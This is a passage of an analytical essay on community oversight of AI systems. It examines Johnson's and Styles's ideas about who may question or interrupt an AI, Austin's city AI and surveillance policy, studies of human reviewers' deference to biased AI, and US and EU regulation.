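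The same difficulty comes up with libraries. Universities pay large sums to Elsevier, a publisher that also collects and analyses data about its readers. Johnson says it controls access to most of the world's published research, which is surely an exaggeration, since several other large publishers sell journals too. He warns that libraries could become "tenants" of a few "data landlords", paying them for storage, access and analysis until the money runs out. He would like libraries to create value from information themselves, for the public good. He also asks, without answering, whether they should analyse their users' data and earn money from it "for ethical ends". Many librarians would say no, because a list of what someone reads is a good guide to what they believe and would have been very useful to the FBI.

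### Tech for Humanity

Johnson could try some of these ideas through Tech for Humanity, which Virginia Tech launched in August 2019. That year his Center for Humanities helped run a workshop, Algorithms That Make You Think, where historians, data scientists and community members examined how algorithms exclude people from decisions and produce unjust results. In 2020 the Mellon Foundation gave $665,000 for a new undergraduate minor and nearly 100 free case studies, according to Virginia Tech's *Mellon Foundation supports creation of a new Pathways minor* (2020).

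Virginia Tech still offers the minor. *Tech for Humanity (TFH) Minor* (2026) lists 18 credit hours for 2026–27, and the required courses include The Skeptic's Guide to AI. Introduction to Technology and Race is one of several options, so students can complete the minor without taking it.

In June 2023 Johnson's center held a one-day summit near Washington with the think tank New America. Virginia Tech (2023) reports that more than 60 people from technology, government, nonprofits and universities discussed subjects such as human rights and automation at work. Shannon Raj Singh, a former human rights counsel at Twitter, described how prosecutors had used cellphone records to investigate a 2005 bombing in Beirut. She warned about relying on such records because "our phones are not us".

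This is a respectable record of teaching and convening people, but it isn't governance if governing means being able to make a company or a court change what it does. A course can produce a better regulator in ten years, but a minor and a summit can't change a risk score that a judge is using today. Virginia Tech's *Tech for Humanity Curriculum Development* says it is time for humanists to "take leadership of technology", and a sceptic would ask who gave them that authority. Engineers could also fairly ask whether humanists understand a system well enough to find its faults, which in the hospital case meant knowing exactly what the program predicted.

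Johnson's own historical work raises a harder objection. Learned Europeans, many of whom we would now call humanists, developed the theory of fetishism and used it to rank peoples, and their training in the humanities didn't stop them. Johnson partly anticipates this in the interview, where he criticises a traditional idea of the humanities that disregards vulnerable people and defends newer fields such as ethnic studies and gender studies. But then protection against such misuse depends on whose interests scholars serve, which a degree in history can't guarantee.

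It is also awkward that Johnson worries about extreme concentrations of wealth, yet one of his models for reform is a billionaire's gift. Stephen Schwarzman, the head of the investment firm Blackstone, gave Oxford more than $188 million for a humanities center with an institute for AI ethics. Such a gift can fund excellent research, but it also lets the donor choose which institution does it.

In the Lafayette lecture, Johnson had spoken of accountability to "the people who have the most to lose". A summit of invited leaders is an odd way to provide that accountability. Virginia Tech promised about 50 "thought leaders" for the second summit, in June 2024 (*Tech for Humanity Summit*, 2024). One panelist was Meme Styles, whose organisation, MEASURE, gives free help with data to groups led by Black, Brown and Indigenous people.

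## 2024 to 2026: who has the authority to question or stop an AI system

In 2024, the year of that second summit, Johnson's company, the Corporation for Public Interest Technology, praised MEASURE as a model for other organisations in its *State-of-the-Field Landscape Survey*. The company prepared the survey for the New Venture Fund (a charity) and a network of universities that teach public interest technology. In 2026, Johnson and Styles wrote together about who should be able to stop an AI system.

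### The company's survey

"Survey" here means an overview of a field, with no questionnaire or sample. The company thanks "key stakeholders" for their conversations but doesn't say who or how many they were, and it names no authors. Johnson, its co-founder and chief executive, supplies an opening quotation, but the views are the company's and he may not have written any particular passage. The findings are best treated as informed opinion.

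The stated purpose is to find commercial opportunities in technology ethics. The company expects regulation to create them, because hospitals, libraries, small firms and police departments will need someone to audit their software, vet it before purchase and train their staff. It also proposes certification levels for government contractors, modelled on the Pentagon's cybersecurity rules. A contractor would start with basic guidelines and training and would need outside audits from the third level up. Part of the forecast is now out of date because it relied on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

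A company that might sell ethics services has an interest in finding that people need them. It acknowledges the general danger, warning that even independent auditors may soften their findings to stay on good terms with industry. Its advice on policing is harder to reconcile with Johnson's histories of the FBI. The company assumes that police will buy surveillance technology and concludes that ethics firms should sell them better tools, vetting and training. But governments can sometimes decline to buy it. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin City Council passes TRUST Act* reports that the council dropped a planned vote on AI security cameras for city parks, which protesters called a temporary victory.

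The company is wary of talk about existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. It argues that large technology firms use this danger to attract investment and to present themselves as the ones to trust with it. It adds that too much attention to global threats can hide how AI already amplifies bias and harms vulnerable people. But it calls existential risk a subject of serious debate, and says it doesn't mean to dismiss dangers such as the spread of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

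Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher (2023) had already answered arguments of this kind in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*. They want people to separate the politics of a risk from how serious it is, and they warn that a feud between the two camps could leave both short- and long-term risks unmanaged. That seems right to me about the first complaint, since a firm can profit from a true warning.

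Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the complaint about attention in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Reading about catastrophe made people more worried about it but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more than catastrophe did. The experiments can't show, though, how legislators and funders divide their limited time and money.

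The two camps are closer on remedies than the company suggests. The company objects that Anthropic, an AI developer it otherwise praises, judges the safety of its own models, and people who worry about catastrophe object to this too. In October 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their makers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic said, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

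### Styles's theory and the lone reviewer

According to the company's survey, audits also often miss biases that users notice once a system is running. Styles built her Theory of Interrogative Reasoning around people like those users. She sets it out with three co-authors in an essay for the Social Science Research Council, *Interrogative Reasoning and the Problem with the “Human in the Loop”* (Styles, Williams and colleagues, 2026). Each author signs a separate section, so readers can tell who makes which argument.

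Styles asks who is close enough to a harm to recognise it early, whom institutions believe when they see evidence of it, and when those people get a chance to change or pause the system. She derives five principles:

1. People closest to a harm can spot it first, and this is a form of expertise.
2. Accountability needs several people in the loop, because one distant decision-maker can't examine complicated harms alone.
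3. Questioning has to continue, since bias changes as a system grows and its setting changes.
4. A community's warning has influence only if the institution believes it.
5. An accurate warning achieves little if it arrives too late or the institution responds too slowly.

In an interview (Styles and Rangel-Pacheco, 2026, *Bringing Communities into the Loop*), she criticizes the safeguard of a human in the loop. She objects that one person "with all their biases", who may have no experience of the harm in question, decides for a whole community. She even calls the safeguard dangerous, presumably because it lets an institution wrongly believe that somebody is protecting people.

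Research on human reviewers gives her some support. For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates with help from a simulated AI. Without the AI, or with an unbiased one, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they favoured it too, up to 90 percent of the time. Some followed biased advice even when they thought the advice was poor.

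Experienced staff can reduce the racial disparities an algorithm would produce. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, examined four years of decisions by workers who chose which reports about children to investigate, with an algorithm's risk score in front of them. Following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 percent gap between the investigation rates for Black and White children, which the workers' judgement reduced to 9 percent.

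Those workers weren't members of the families under investigation, so closeness in Styles's sense doesn't explain their success. They looked at each case as a whole and adjusted for what the algorithm couldn't account for. A reviewer's knowledge and freedom to disagree therefore seem to matter a great deal, and "dangerous" is too strong as a general verdict. Neither study tested Styles's alternative, a group of affected people, which might defer to a machine as readily as one person does.

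Jose Teran, the chief technology officer of Huston-Tillotson University in Austin, turns her theory into instructions for engineers. Before training a model, a team would write down who benefits from its goal, who bears the risk and how else it could define success. It would then release the system in stages, with time set aside for questions at each one. Teran also wants fixed thresholds at which odd results in the data or reports of harm could pause a release. He writes that questioning "becomes symbolic" if it can't change what happens.

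### Johnson's argument

Johnson's own section is short and is more about government than engineering. He calls the framework "a theory of power". In his view, asking whether a system is accurate isn't enough, because someone has already decided what accuracy means. The hospital program, which he doesn't mention, is a good example. It predicted costs accurately, but patients had no say in whether cost was the right thing to predict.

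He then asks whose reports of harm institutions believe, and who must believe them before institutions act. He doesn't expect regulation to fix this. AI spreads faster than legislators can work, and they typically step in after a system is established in hiring, benefits or policing and the harm has grown. He thinks the problem would remain even if they acted faster, because people who write rules far from the affected communities tend to build in the assumptions of the powerful.

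Communities therefore need other means of governing AI, which Johnson calls "democratic interrogation". In his view, they already understand the harm and lack only the authority to make anyone act on it. He wants structures in which "proximity to harm confers standing, not suspicion". "Suspicion" is a pointed word here because Johnson is a historian of the FBI, which opened files on people because they belonged to Black organisations. He says he isn't arguing against technical expertise, only that it isn't sufficient, and he ends by demanding the power to interrupt a system, not just observe it.

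In his 2019 essay, Johnson wanted humanists to guide technology. He would now give authority to the people a system affects, who have a better claim to it than professors do. But he leaves out most of the procedure. Courts have rules for deciding who has standing, which is the right to bring a case. Johnson doesn't explain who would grant standing over an AI system, how people would prove they were close to the harm, or who could end an interruption. Teran's thresholds come closest to an answer, but he doesn't say where to set them.

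### Does regulation come too late?

The European Union's AI Act is an obvious counterexample to Johnson's claim about timing. Under the Act, as the Corporation for Public Interest Technology explained in 2024, the maker of a high-risk system, such as one for credit scoring or hiring, must show that it complies before putting it on the market. (The company overstates the role of independent assessors, since the Act lets most of these makers assess themselves.)

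The EU has since postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Employers and lenders can keep using such systems in the meantime, so Johnson's claim looks stronger after the delay. But the delay was a political choice, and law doesn't have to arrive late. Regulators have long required drug companies to prove that medicines work before selling them.

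US politicians are also fighting over whether the federal government or the states may make the rules. Johnson notes that federal officials have tried to override, challenge or limit state AI laws in favour of one national approach. The dispute was unresolved in early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress to regulate the most advanced AI. None is law, and none would override stronger state laws. A bill that Anthropic circulated would override some of them, but the company has promised to rewrite that part, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

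California's law on advanced AI has applied since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. They require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. They would do little for a tenant rejected by a scoring program, so Johnson is right that the fight over federal power can miss something more basic. Some rules do cover everyday decisions, such as New York City's rules on automated hiring tools, in force since July 2023, though Johnson's company has doubts about how well the city can enforce them.

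UT Austin's *Ethics First* reports that a Texas law, House Bill 149, restricts how local governments can regulate AI. The law also bans developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. According to a memo by Austin's chief information officer, Kerrica Laake, a worse outcome for one group isn't enough to prove intent (Laake (2025), *Staff Response to Artificial Intelligence Resolution 20250424-055*). A program like the hospital's, which nobody meant to be unfair, would presumably be legal.

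### What changed in Austin

In Austin, Styles has also tried out her theory with the city government. MEASURE, the city and the Austin AI Alliance held five meetings called Communities in the Loop in 2025 and 2026, with about 409 residents in all. Zameshia Williams, who co-wrote the essay, writes that the residents took part as "cogovernors" and that their views "directly informed municipal AI policy recommendations". Whether the residents changed policy depends on what the city did with those recommendations.

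In April 2025, seven months before the first meeting, the city council had already passed a resolution calling for human review of every use of AI. In the same resolution, the council told staff to suspend any tool that showed discriminatory bias in breach of the city's guidelines, and ruled out policing decisions based solely on AI. That September the Austin Technology Commission, which advises the council, recommended public notice and at least one public forum before the city signed contracts for AI or surveillance technology.

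The meetings were part of a separate commitment, which the Open Government Partnership's *Explore and establish a process for AI accountability* records. Austin promised to build a system through which staff and residents could report errors, bias and abuse in the city's AI. MEASURE was a partner, and the city was supposed to have the system running by December 2025. On December 23, Laake described this work as still under way, which suggests it was late. She planned a registry of the city's AI systems and revised risk assessments, but her memo doesn't mention MEASURE's meetings.

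In 2026 the council passed a substantial law, the TRUST ordinance, which sets rules for how city departments buy, use and review surveillance technology. Y'ALL, City Hall (2026), an unofficial tracker of council business, records a 10–0 vote on April 23. The resolution behind the ordinance (City of Austin, 2026) includes a warning about governments "targeting politically disfavored groups", a phrase that fits what the FBI did to King. There is little reason to credit MEASURE's meetings with the law, because Council Member Chito Vela introduced it and the Technology Commission had asked for something similar before MEASURE held the first meeting.

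Styles presented MEASURE's report to the commission on July 8, 2026. GatherGov's *Austin, Texas Development News* (2026), a machine-made summary of the session, lists six recommendations. The city had already promised two of them, a registry of AI systems and continued human oversight. The others include more public education about AI, ways to hold the city accountable, and a permanent community body on AI. The summary describes this body as advisory, so it would have less power than one with the right to interrupt that Johnson and Styles want.

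On September 9 the commission formally backed the report, according to the City of Austin's *Meetings of the Technology Commission* (2026). That is progress, and many citizens' reports take longer to win such backing. But the commission "serves in an advisory capacity only", according to a City of Austin review. The report asked for another advisory panel, and nobody had yet gained the authority to switch off an AI system.

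### The pilot

MEASURE is also testing the theory with thirteen community organisations, in a project funded by the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation. Each organisation works through a twelve-step research process, starting by stating the problem it wants to solve, such as the shortage of Black girls in ballet. The team discusses the problem, then an AI system combines the discussion with outside data into a fuller draft. The team checks the draft for stereotypes, invented facts, people left out and descriptions that reduce a community to its troubles, and the system revises it before the team moves on.

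It makes sense to let people talk before they see the AI's version, because Wilson's participants followed the AI so readily. Williams acknowledges that the method is still "unproven", and the results weren't complete in June 2026. To learn whether working in a group makes a difference, MEASURE would need to compare its teams with single reviewers working on the same drafts, and the essay doesn't describe such a comparison.

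Even a good result would leave Johnson's main claim untested, because these teams are correcting text for their own projects and nobody loses money or authority when they reject a paragraph. A police department that has to switch off a system it likes is a much harder case.

### Who speaks for a community, and what they can see

Members of a community disagree, even those closest to a harm. FOX 7 Austin reported that everyone who commented on Austin's surveillance rules in February 2026 supported them, but many acknowledged that cameras can help the police. A family that has lost someone to violence and a family whose son the police keep stopping are both close to harm, and they may have opposing views about the same camera. Styles wants many people in the loop and Teran wants structured deliberation. Both approaches should bring such conflicts into the open, but neither Styles nor Teran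 says who decides when deliberation fails.

Attendance is another difficulty. Styles counts about 150 people at the first meeting, on November 19, 2025, and more than 200 at another on December 2. If both belong to the five in the essay, the other three drew fewer than 60 people between them. People who come to a two-and-a-half-hour meeting on a weekday evening are unlikely to be typical of a city of nearly a million. Williams answers that they were never survey respondents, and that their closeness to harm gave them standing. This argument works better for discovering a problem, since one person's experience can be enough to show that a system fails, than for deciding what everyone else should accept.

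Another risk is that officials listen to residents and then do nothing. The programme for the first meeting, in the City of Austin's *Community in the Loop*, gave half an hour to an introduction to AI and half an hour to hearing from residents. If all 150 people in the room had spoken, each would have had 12 seconds. The City of Austin's *Market Research Report*, a study of public transport, found a deep suspicion among marginalised communities that officials often ask for their feedback but rarely act on it. The GovAI Coalition's *Community Engagement Handbook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) advises governments to report back to participants, which would help a little. Johnson and Teran offer a stronger remedy, a power to stop the system, but Austin hasn't tried it.

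The hardest cases for Styles are harms that nobody can detect from one person's experience. Someone whom Mobile Fortify misidentifies knows at once that the match is wrong. But a Black patient whom the hospital program passed over could know that she was ill and had no extra help, not that a White patient with fewer illnesses had got a place. Researchers found that pattern by comparing many patients' records.

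Teran allows for both kinds of knowledge, because his thresholds respond to statistical anomalies as well as complaints. But somebody has to collect the figures by race and let outsiders see them, so a community with the power to interrupt a system would also need the power to demand the system's data.
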